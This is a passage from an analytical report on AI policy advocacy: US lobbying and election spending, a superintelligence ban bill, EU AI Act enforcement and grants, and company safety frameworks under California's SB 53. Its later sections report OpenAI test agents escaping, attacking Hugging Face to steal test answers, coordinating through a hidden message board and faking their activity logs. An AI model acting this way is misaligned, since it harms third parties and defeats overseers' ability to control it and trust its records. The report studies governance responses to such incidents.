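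One reader doubted that the number of lobbyists is a good measure of influence. Green-Lowe agreed that total spending would be better, but had cited the industry's 299 lobbyists to argue that so many people could not all fail to notice a bill for months. If that is right, advocates gain little by keeping quiet. In the discussion of Green-Lowe's *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, another reader argued that strict rules would push investment towards other countries. The reply was that a company that built a new data centre abroad would still have to follow American rules unless it also stopped doing business in America.

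The centre, which was devoted to lobbying Congress, could not raise enough money to survive, although funders were spending millions of dollars on AI governance. Its closure is poor evidence that lobbying fails, because it closed before anyone could see what a longer campaign would achieve. The closure also does not prove that funders undervalued advocacy in general. They may have doubted this organisation or its proposals, and within a year MIRI had received $10 million to warn about the dangers of AI.

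Opinion in the field seems to have moved towards Green-Lowe's view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders in AI safety named advocacy, policy and governance as the top priorities. The essay's author runs a think tank that does this kind of work and warns readers to discount the argument for that reason.

### Money in elections

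US charities such as MIRI may not legally support candidates, so other organisations campaigned on AI policy in the 2026 midterm elections. Most of their spending went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in 2025 to oppose what it saw as excessive regulation, with more than $100 million in funding commitments.

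Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, set up a rival network. It has one super PAC for each party and a non-profit, Public First, that promotes safety and transparency. Public First does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to it, according to Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. By comparison, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a record for the company (Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026)).

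Briefings may convince a legislator that the warnings are right, but the legislator may still vote no for fear of a well-funded opponent. The promise of election spending in the legislator's favour makes a yes vote less risky. But it also makes the campaign for regulation depend heavily on Anthropic, a company that the rules would cover. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and it backed SB 53, but its money is unlikely to help candidates who want to close it down, so groups calling for a ban cannot count on this network's support.

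### The ban bill and the lawsuit

On 30 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat of AI and complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence with a seat in the Cabinet (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*).

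The bill goes further than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has 134,015 signatures. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments could lift once scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

Like the AI Act, a ban needs definitions that a prosecutor can use. Since there is no settled test for superintelligence, the bill also covers systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Reason* magazine objected in November 2026 that this would make some existing AI illegal. The new department would have to decide which tests reveal a forbidden trait and how to inspect companies that deny their systems have one. Campaigners who want a ban would then face the same questions about staff and expertise as those who want a regulator.

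Some groups went to court instead. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced systems. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. The extinction statement is the best known of those warnings. A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress, but a judge would have to accept that a general law on business conduct can be used to stop an entire line of research.

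### Has public concern become law?

Public concern about AI was widespread from early on. In 2023 a Center for AI Safety release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. In October 2026 a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre linked to the Associated Press, found that most US adults thought AI was developing too fast. Neither finding shows how many people would change their vote over AI, which is part of what *The Advocacy Strategy Framework* calls "will". People who want AI to slow down may also be worried about their jobs or a nearby data centre rather than extinction. ControlAI turns away some of the people most ready to act by refusing to support moratoriums on data centres, because they do not address the extinction risk.

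None of the main bills to control the most powerful AI systems had become US federal law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identified three serious proposals besides the ban. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Position in early December 2026 |
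|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban | Introduced, not passed |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Has a Republican backer | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | The least prescriptive of the three | Revised, not passed |
| Sobel's proposal in the UK | Ban on superintelligence | Government opposed |

Some states have passed frontier AI safety laws, and the lead sponsors of three of them called for better protection in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). At the federal level, the debate has changed more than the law. None of the three regulatory proposals would override stronger state rules, which Hashim and colleagues consider a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

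Campaigners may deserve part of the credit, since a demand for a total ban can make a licence look moderate. But the bills also followed alarming incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The state legislators cited AI agents that hacked real companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. MIRI itself attributes the new "global conversation" to such incidents, a resignation from Anthropic, and calls for a slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. The years of briefings probably mattered most because they meant some legislators already had a proposal when these events occurred.

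The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Because no statute backs this demand, a later administration could drop it without a vote in Congress.

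## 2024 to 2026: working on how the EU AI Act is applied

The EU had the kind of statute that American campaigners lacked, but few organisations could have put the AI Act into practice when it entered into force on 1 August 2024. A welfare office that wanted software for fraud checks would have to assess the effect on people's rights, but it had no official template. The software's developer had no agreed technical standard for accuracy or bias, and most claimants had no AI regulator to complain to. The groups that had campaigned for the Act now had to decide how much effort to put into filling these gaps.

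### What adoption left open

The Commission had to explain the Act's vaguer terms. In February 2025 it published guidelines on the banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, but its guidance on high-risk systems took longer. In July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think-tank specialising in data protection, still listed guidelines on risk management, quality management and monitoring products after their sale as forthcoming.

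Much of the detail on how the Act applies to general-purpose models is in a code of practice on transparency, copyright and safety. Developers can sign the code or meet the Act's duties in another way. The code was one of the items in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that came late. The Act set a deadline of May 2025, and the code appeared that July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

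Two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for high-risk systems. Nobody has to follow the standards, but once the EU officially accepts one, regulators must presume that a developer who follows it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission therefore calls the standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". The two bodies missed their August 2025 deadline.

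Most governments were late as well. By 2 August 2025, each member state had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify products. In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). A tracker kept by the Future of Life Institute showed that on 17 June nine countries had both authorities, 12 had partial arrangements and six had none.

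These delays became the official reason for amending the Act. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. In its preamble, legislators blamed delays to standards and national authorities for a heavier burden on companies than expected. National governments approved this text through the Council, although two-thirds of them had still not finished naming their own authorities in mid-June.

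The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Omnibus.

| Date | What applies | Delay or amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First bans; duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI | Omnibus later softened the staff duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities | Most countries missed the deadline |
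| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins; chatbots must identify themselves and deepfakes need labels | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material; existing generators must mark their output | Omnibus added the ban |
| 2 August 2027 | Each country must have a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | Postponed by a year |
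| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and education | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws | Postponed from August 2027 |

The Omnibus weakened some provisions and strengthened others. Employers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that help them learn. But legislators also used the Omnibus to ban "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Campaigners who treated the Omnibus only as a threat could have missed a chance to add protections like this.

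### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces the duties on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and the national authorities.

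On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models might pose the most serious risks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been "very cooperative" until then.

By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, probably because much of the Act works like product safety law, which concerns what a company puts on the market. If the EU's AI Office decides that the Act does not cover such incidents, even a well-staffed regulator could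 do little about them without new legislation.

National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, and their readiness can be uneven even within one country. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published in August by the Danish newspaper B.T., reported that Denmark had no national route for complaints about the rules that had just begun to apply. Yet Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the country's digital agency, had completed its first inspections for banned practices by September, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Danish officials could apparently inspect a company for a banned practice, but someone misled by an unlabelled chatbot had nowhere in Denmark to complain.

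### Three kinds of work

American advocates had already been through this stage with other laws. *Beyond the Win*, by Stachowiak and colleagues, draws on interviews to divide advocates' work after a policy passes into three kinds.

Administrative advocacy is the attempt to influence the rules an agency writes to apply a law. Advocates supply research, answer consultations and bring together the people the rules will affect. They may want to keep a law's main provisions intact, or to limit the damage from a law they opposed.

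Implementation advocacy helps the agency and others carry out the policy. Advocates might check that the agency spends its budget on time, tell people about a new service, train local officials, or find private money for monitoring. Implementation advocacy is narrower than implementation work, which covers all three kinds. Several interviewees said a well-run programme is also easier to defend when somebody tries to cut it.

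Ongoing capacity maintenance means keeping enough contacts and support among legislators to prevent them from undoing the policy after an election.

The researchers set out to study how advocates "pivot" from a campaign to implementation, but dropped this idea because their interviewees described the two as parallel work. The case of the $70,000 for children's summer meals helps explain why. The advocates later concluded that they should have built support inside the education agency before the vote, but they had had little time to do so. If a group waits until it has won a law before turning to implementation, the agency may already have started drafting rules without anyone who understands the law's purpose.

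A small win may not justify much more effort, however. Following a $70,000 grant scheme through rulemaking could easily cost an organisation much of that sum in salaries. Some interviewees thought advocates should leave only a few staff to protect a past win and move on to the next bill, handing the remaining work to non-profits that are better at training and technical help. That can work if someone agrees to take over, but an organisation cannot assume that anyone will.

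The European experience mostly supports the finding about parallel work. Three years before the Act became law, the 2021 coalition was already complaining about how many staff national authorities would have. The Omnibus then forced campaigners to defend the Act's text to legislators while they were also trying to influence guidance. A group that had replaced its parliamentary staff with standards experts in 2024 would have needed those staff again by 2026.

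The Future of Life Institute still does administrative advocacy in Brussels while it campaigns elsewhere against superintelligence. In autumn 2026, the European Commission was consulting on how the AI Office should conduct cases about AI systems. Rijo (2026) explained in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Office can impose a fine, up to a ten-year limit. Companies would see the Office's file only through outside advisers.

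The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports both provisions and asks for better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Stronger protection could affect whether an engineer or a rival company is willing to report a violation. The institute submitted the feedback on 19 November, so it is too early to know whether the Commission will change the draft.

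### What kind of agency is an AI regulator?

Stachowiak and colleagues recommend that advocates study the agency before choosing their tactics. They use James Q. Wilson's four types of agency, which are based on whether an agency's work is visible and whether its results are visible. The last column of the table extends the types to AI.

| Type | Work visible? | Results visible? | US example | Similar task for an AI regulator |
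|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Postal service | Getting nudification apps out of app stores |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety regulator | Reviewing developers' evidence about catastrophic risks |
| Craft | No | Yes | FBI | Tracing the maker of a banned system |
| Coping | No | No | Police departments | Giving companies informal advice on whether a system is high-risk |

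A single regulator can have tasks of all four types, so advocates need different information for each type. They can search an app store themselves and count the nudification apps still on sale. To judge reviews of catastrophic risk, they would need to know, for example, whether the AI Office ever rejects a developer's evidence or runs its own tests. When staff give companies informal advice, managers may be able to find out that it was wrong only through complaints and independent audits.

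Wilson also expected agencies to resist coordinating with one another, to protect their autonomy. This is a particular problem for the AI Act, because a complaint about a biased hiring system might involve a market surveillance authority, a data protection authority and an equality body. The heads of all three may see cooperation as a loss of control. One Irish group, discussed below, has funding to press for such bodies to exchange information. If Wilson was right, that is a sensible use of an outsider's time.

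Agencies also answer to several parties whose goals can conflict. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a Lead Scientific Adviser for the AI Office, whose work covers innovation and AI adoption as well as model testing. An official who has to both promote and restrict a technology will hear from companies every week about promoting it, while civil society groups may be the only outsiders who regularly ask about restricting it.

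### Ambiguity and conflict

The political scientist Richard Matland proposed a different test, which concerns the policy instead of the agency. Its two questions are how unclear the policy's goals or means are and how much people disagree about them. The answers suggest what will decide whether implementation succeeds. Each part of the table includes an example from the AI Act.

| | Clear goals and means | Unclear goals or means |
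|---|---|---|
| Little conflict | **Administrative:** resources decide. Chatbots must identify themselves | **Experimental:** local conditions decide. Regulatory sandboxes |
| Strong conflict | **Political:** power decides. The date on which high-risk duties apply | **Symbolic:** the strength of coalitions decides. Fundamental rights impact assessments |

Checking whether chatbots identify themselves mainly requires a regulator to have enough staff. More than 180 organisations had signed a related code on marking AI-generated content by early August 2026, which suggests many companies see little reason to resist this part of the law. Regulatory sandboxes are also fairly uncontroversial, but nobody knows the best way to run one. Under Matland's framework, countries would try different versions and compare the results, so an advocate who insisted on identical rules everywhere could do harm.

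Those who wanted to delay the high-risk duties had enough votes. The date was already clear, so better guidance would not have settled the dispute. Technical experts had less to offer here than people with contacts in parliaments and governments, which is the reason to maintain those contacts after a win.

Impact assessments are harder to implement because the coalition and its opponents disagreed about them and the final text leaves a lot open. Matland's framework suggests reducing either the conflict or the ambiguity. A detailed official template would reduce the ambiguity, but it might also revive the conflict by showing some of those who voted for the vague text that they had agreed to more than they wanted.

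### Paying for implementation work

Three weeks after the Act entered into force, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the legal conditions for civil society, published *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024), a paper advising campaigners and funders. The paper identified five kinds of capacity that groups would need: coordination, research, advocacy in Brussels and national capitals, strategic litigation, and campaigning. It recommended using the coming decisions on how to apply the Act to keep the bans strict and to challenge the exemptions for national security and migration, and warned that companies could use the same decisions to widen loopholes.

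ECNL also wanted groups to prepare test cases early, because the Act overlaps with data protection, equality and digital markets law. The European AI & Society Fund had commissioned the report and ECNL later shared one of the Fund's grants, so ECNL had an interest in concluding that funders should pay for this work. But the delays of the next two years bore out its view that the important decisions were still to come.

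The European AI & Society Fund put €4 million into a programme called Making Regulation Work. According to the Fund's *Announcing €2m further grantmaking to support work on AI & Society*, the first €370,000 went to three organisations experienced in legal action: Foxglove in Britain, the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) in Germany and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL). An open call then attracted 61 applications, from which the Fund chose ten for grants of up to €60,000.

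The European AI & Society Fund's *New grantees start work to put social justice at the heart* describes the ten grantees' plans. Many worked in a single country, which made sense since so many decisions had moved to national authorities. In Italy, the Hermes Center and The Good Lobby received €60,000 to coordinate a network that would press for a human rights authority and workable ways to seek redress. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, received €15,280 for work that included impact assessments. In Brussels, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe planned to bring campaigners and officials together at each important stage.

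The grant most relevant to the welfare office gave ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights €60,000 to influence the Commission's template for impact assessments, because they considered the Act's provision "relatively weak and amenable to a tick-box implementation approach". This administrative advocacy will have recovered something that negotiators removed in 2023 if the template requires an office to consult claimants or explain why a risk is acceptable, rather than just tick boxes.

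In January 2026 the Fund began a further round of two-year grants, worth €1.8 million in all. Of the 24 existing grantees that submitted proposals, 14 received money and ten lost their support. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations* gives plans for each:

- ICCL's Enforce unit received the largest grant, €200,000, to encourage cooperation between Irish regulators and investigate how public bodies buy and use AI.
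- The European Disability Forum received €160,000, partly to teach its national members how to use the Act's complaints procedures.
- EDRi received €120,000 to monitor how countries enforce the Act and to seek redress through complaints and strategic litigation, among other work.
- GFF received €105,000 to extend a centre that already helps others use EU digital law against large technology companies.

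These plans show a real move towards enforcement, since they require lawyers and investigators as well as people who can draft amendments. But not all of the €1.8 million was for the AI Act. Eight of the 14 could receive unrestricted money, and several planned to work on data centres, generative AI or other laws. EDRi also intended to keep opposing the general growth of AI. Funding this broader work may be wiser for a small funder than focusing strictly on one law, because legislators had just shown how quickly they could change its timetable.

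### Seats on standards committees

Most campaigners know parliaments much better than they know standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act in a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members spend years discussing technical drafts in several working groups, and their employers or national organisations usually pay for this. A large developer can send a specialist to each group and treat the expense as part of bringing a product to market, while a consumer organisation has to find a grant for each additional expert. The developer may also have employees on the national committees that feed into the European one.

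In 2024 the Fund awarded €105,120 through December 2025 to ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting. Under the grant, ANEC's AI expert was to contribute to two working groups and a task group on technical coherence. ANEC also took part in a task group on inclusiveness, recruited someone for a new group on cybersecurity, and taught other organisations how standards work. The 2026 grant of €118,800 over two years comes to €59,400 a year, perhaps enough for one specialist. ANEC's stated aim was to "counterbalance" the interests of large technology companies, but with so few people it has to choose which drafts to read closely.

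The imbalance matters because a technical standard can contain a political choice. A standard that specifies which of the rival fairness measures from the *Machine Bias* dispute developers should use would settle that question for thousands of products. The coalition of 2021 had wanted legislators to make such decisions. Legislators left many of them open, so the people drafting the standards have more influence than their technical role might suggest.

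Funding can help a small group take part in drafting standards. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms, credits the Fund's support with allowing it to hire more full-time staff and then lead the drafting of a Dutch technical agreement. Leading the drafting gives a group more direct influence than commenting on someone else's text. However, the evidence comes from the grantee's own statement and concerns only access to the process. Nobody has yet shown that the agreement protects people better as a result, and it is a national agreement, not one of the European standards on which the Act relies.

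Once legislators accepted missing standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, companies that disliked those duties had less reason to help finish the standards quickly, a problem that better representation would not prevent. This incentive does not mean that the companies caused the delay, since writing standards for a new technology is difficult and consensus takes time. The Omnibus set new dates, so the duties should now apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready, though legislators could postpone them again.

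### Complaints and lawsuits

The American interviewees preferred partnering with agencies to opposing them, but European digital rights groups have relied much more on complaints and lawsuits, sometimes with good results.

Homo Digitalis, a Greek group, and its allies complained to the national data protection authority about Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. They also complained about the Greek ministry responsible for migration and asylum, which was using surveillance technology in refugee camps. The authority fined Clearview €20 million and the ministry €175,000. At the time, these were its highest fines against a private company and a public body.

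In 2023 the Fund paid for Homo Digitalis's first full-time employee, which gave a group with a record of successful complaints the means to work on AI full-time. The grant cannot have led to the fine against Clearview, which dates from 2022. The group has since received €48,000 to build a Greek network on the AI Act and €118,500 for work that includes Greece's first public register of AI systems used by the authorities.

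In Spain, the journalism foundation Civio sued for access to BOSCO, the software that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The government resisted, and Civio won in the Supreme Court after years of litigation. Civio started the case before the Fund existed but later received its support, including a grant of €77,000 in 2026. It plans to use the ruling against other public bodies that cite intellectual property or security to keep their algorithms secret. A partnership with officials would have been unlikely to secure access to BOSCO, because they were refusing to release the code.

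These cases contradict the American finding less than they seem to. The interviewees warned against treating the implementing agency as an enemy. Homo Digitalis opposed a company and a ministry, but it gave the data protection authority evidence and a reason to act. The Americans' examples also included school meals and early learning, where the agency provides a service and everyone may want it to succeed. A regulator that enforces a law against companies already has opponents, and a well-prepared complaint can help it.

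*Beyond the Win* is against watchdogs in places, but in a later chapter it suggests forming them to monitor how agencies write and apply rules on highly contested subjects, where the public may prefer neutral experts to politicians. Much of AI policy fits that description. The claim that adversarial methods are less useful is therefore reasonable advice for groups commenting on draft guidance, but a poor general rule for enforcement.

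The Fund's announcements don't show how often such methods succeed, because they include victories but no count of complaints that regulators ignored or courts rejected. Both successes relied on laws older than the AI Act, on data protection in Greece and on access to public information in Spain. Since August 2026, people have also been able to use the AI Act itself to send the AI Office complaints about the systems it supervises. Under the Act, staff of AI companies can report violations confidentially, and companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer through a separate channel.

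The new ban on nudification apps may provide some of the first cases. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* says that victims and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, so a group could comment on how the ban should be interpreted and help someone use it at the same time.

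The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a claimant wrongly flagged by a welfare office's software will have to wait longer to rely on them. According to the European AI & Society Fund's *Grantee Database*, the two-year grant for EDRi's complaints and litigation began in January 2026. It will end about a month after the rules take effect.

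## 2023 to 2026: turning safety commitments into company practice

While European campaigners worked on the AI Act through regulators and courts, other organisations worked on AI companies' own rules, especially their frontier safety frameworks. These frameworks began in 2023 as a voluntary policy at one company. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own framework.

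A framework can still achieve very little. Suppose a developer publishes a promise not to release any model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To keep it, the developer also has to run the tests and hold back any model that fails them. Outsiders may be unable to check this, because often only the developer's staff have seen the results. Even if an auditor confirms that the developer followed its framework, the risk falls only if the tests can detect the dangerous ability and the safeguards work.

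### The proposal and the first policies

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. It defined four "AI Safety Levels", according to the educational website AISafety.info. A week later ARC Evals, a research group that tested models for dangerous abilities, explained the general idea. The group had been consulting several parties about it, and a California state senator and a British minister had already discussed it in public. ARC Evals became the independent non-profit METR that December.

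METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things that a good policy should cover:

- the test results that would show it is unsafe to make models more capable
- the protective measures needed to contain the danger
- the procedures for catching early warning signs
- whether the developer will pause if its protections cannot keep up
- how outsiders can verify and criticise all this, and how the developer will avoid rushed or secret changes to the policy.

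In METR's main example, a developer finds that its model could help someone build a biological weapon. The developer would have to stop every user, including its own staff, from getting that help, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. If it could not secure the weights, it should not develop any more models with that ability until it could.

METR was unusually open about how it expected the policies to help. It hoped they would appeal to people who feared a catastrophe and to people who thought it too early to worry, because the decision to stop would depend on test results. Companies could adopt them quickly, and outsiders could then compare and criticise the policies. Regulators could eventually draw on tested methods and hire experienced people. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. Some readers worried that it seemed to be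 offering them as a substitute for regulation, so in October 2023 it added that this was not the intention.

It also addressed the risk that careful developers might slow down while others rushed ahead. It suggested an escape clause for a developer that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer could then continue, but would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

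OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR had hoped that more than one developer would act within a few months, and this happened. In eight months, an idea that Clarke might have classed as tactics research had become policy at three leading developers. But each company could rewrite its policy at any time, and nobody could penalise it for breaking its commitments.

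### Sixteen signatures in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

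METR's limits were based on what a model can do, whereas the Seoul thresholds were based on risk, which is harder to measure because it also depends on who uses the model and how well the safeguards hold. The commitments gave outside groups a list of companies and a deadline, but no government could punish a company that missed the deadline.

Some signatories missed the deadline. By June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta published its framework days before the Paris summit.

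### Frameworks enter the law

In July 2025 the EU's code of practice gave a regulator, the AI Office, a role in overseeing companies' safety commitments. The Commission appointed independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could take part. The code's safety chapter commits developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office and decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must also report to the Office on each model and, with some exceptions, have outside evaluators test it. Meta refused to sign. If a signatory ignores its framework, the Office has reason to ask whether the company is meeting its legal duties under the EU AI Act, which the Office can enforce with fines.

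After vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The month after the report, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow their advice, according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53 along with two of SB 1047's sponsors.

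The bill changed as it went through the legislature, according to the California Assembly. The mid-2025 version would have required developers to publish a "safety and security protocol" covering catastrophes with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and to report serious incidents to the attorney general. A later version called for a "frontier AI framework", lowered the threshold to 50 deaths, and sent reports to the state's emergency office. Both versions required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but neither specified how safe a model had to be.

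The law made large developers' own frameworks enforceable. WSGR Data Advisor explains that a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to comply with its framework, makes prohibited deceptive statements, or does not publish and report what the law requires. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

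The attorney general can enforce a company's promise to pause at a particular test score, but has little to enforce if the company only promises to "consider" a pause. Lawyers will therefore tend to recommend the vaguer wording. Publishing changes to these commitments makes it visible when a company weakens them, but does not prevent it from doing so.

SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed the group of people who qualify for whistleblower protection.

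| Date | Document | What it added | Legal penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | First company policy | Tests tied to a promise to pause | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Deadline for publishing; thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Framework goes to a regulator | Indirect, through the AI Act's fines since August 2026 |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | Duty to follow one's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation since January 2026 |

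New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Outside experts have also turned to how to carry out such laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a guide to decisions California still has to make, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. By the time it appeared, one contributor had joined the state's emergency office, which receives the reports, another had joined Anthropic, and an adviser had joined OpenAI. These moves are roughly what Dafoe's field-building strategy was meant to achieve, but they also mean that some of the people who advised the state on checking AI companies now work for those companies.

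### Did OpenAI follow its framework?

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, February 2026). OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the company's framework required safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put those safeguards in place before the release.

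OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said in Fortune that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work independently for long periods. Whether OpenAI had complied with its published framework therefore depended on what one sentence meant. An auditor could not have settled that question by testing how independently the model worked.

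The case shows that a small group without any access to a company can press it to comply by comparing a published promise with a published safety report. Before 2026, a discrepancy would have led to an embarrassing article, but under SB 53 the attorney general could pursue it as an alleged violation.

### An attack that nobody had to report

A much more serious event tested the law that summer, when OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. They were trying to steal the answers to an internal test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found a message board that others had set up in OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

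At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency office said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires reports of critical safety incidents, which, according to the law firm DWT (2025), include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The attack physically injured nobody, so OpenAI could have complied with the duty to report incidents without reporting it, even though the company had lost control of hundreds of agents.

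The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it. Officials then had to look for other powers to respond to it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. State attorneys general told the company in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that they intended to take "decisive action". At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

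Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the state could by then have been setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against loss of control. Both had fought for the bill. Its first annual audits were due in 2026, and it is hard to know whether they would have been finished by June or found the flaw. Wiener and Calvin's claim about reporting is stronger, since a wider definition would at least have given the state a right to the information.

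OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, a year after lobbying against it. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. That benefit to OpenAI would not necessarily make the rules worse.

The state will soon publish some evidence of its own. According to the law firm ZwillGen, from January 2027 the emergency office must produce an annual summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce one of whistleblower reports. A summary with few entries might mean that little went wrong or that the reporting threshold was too high.

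### Auditors and their limits

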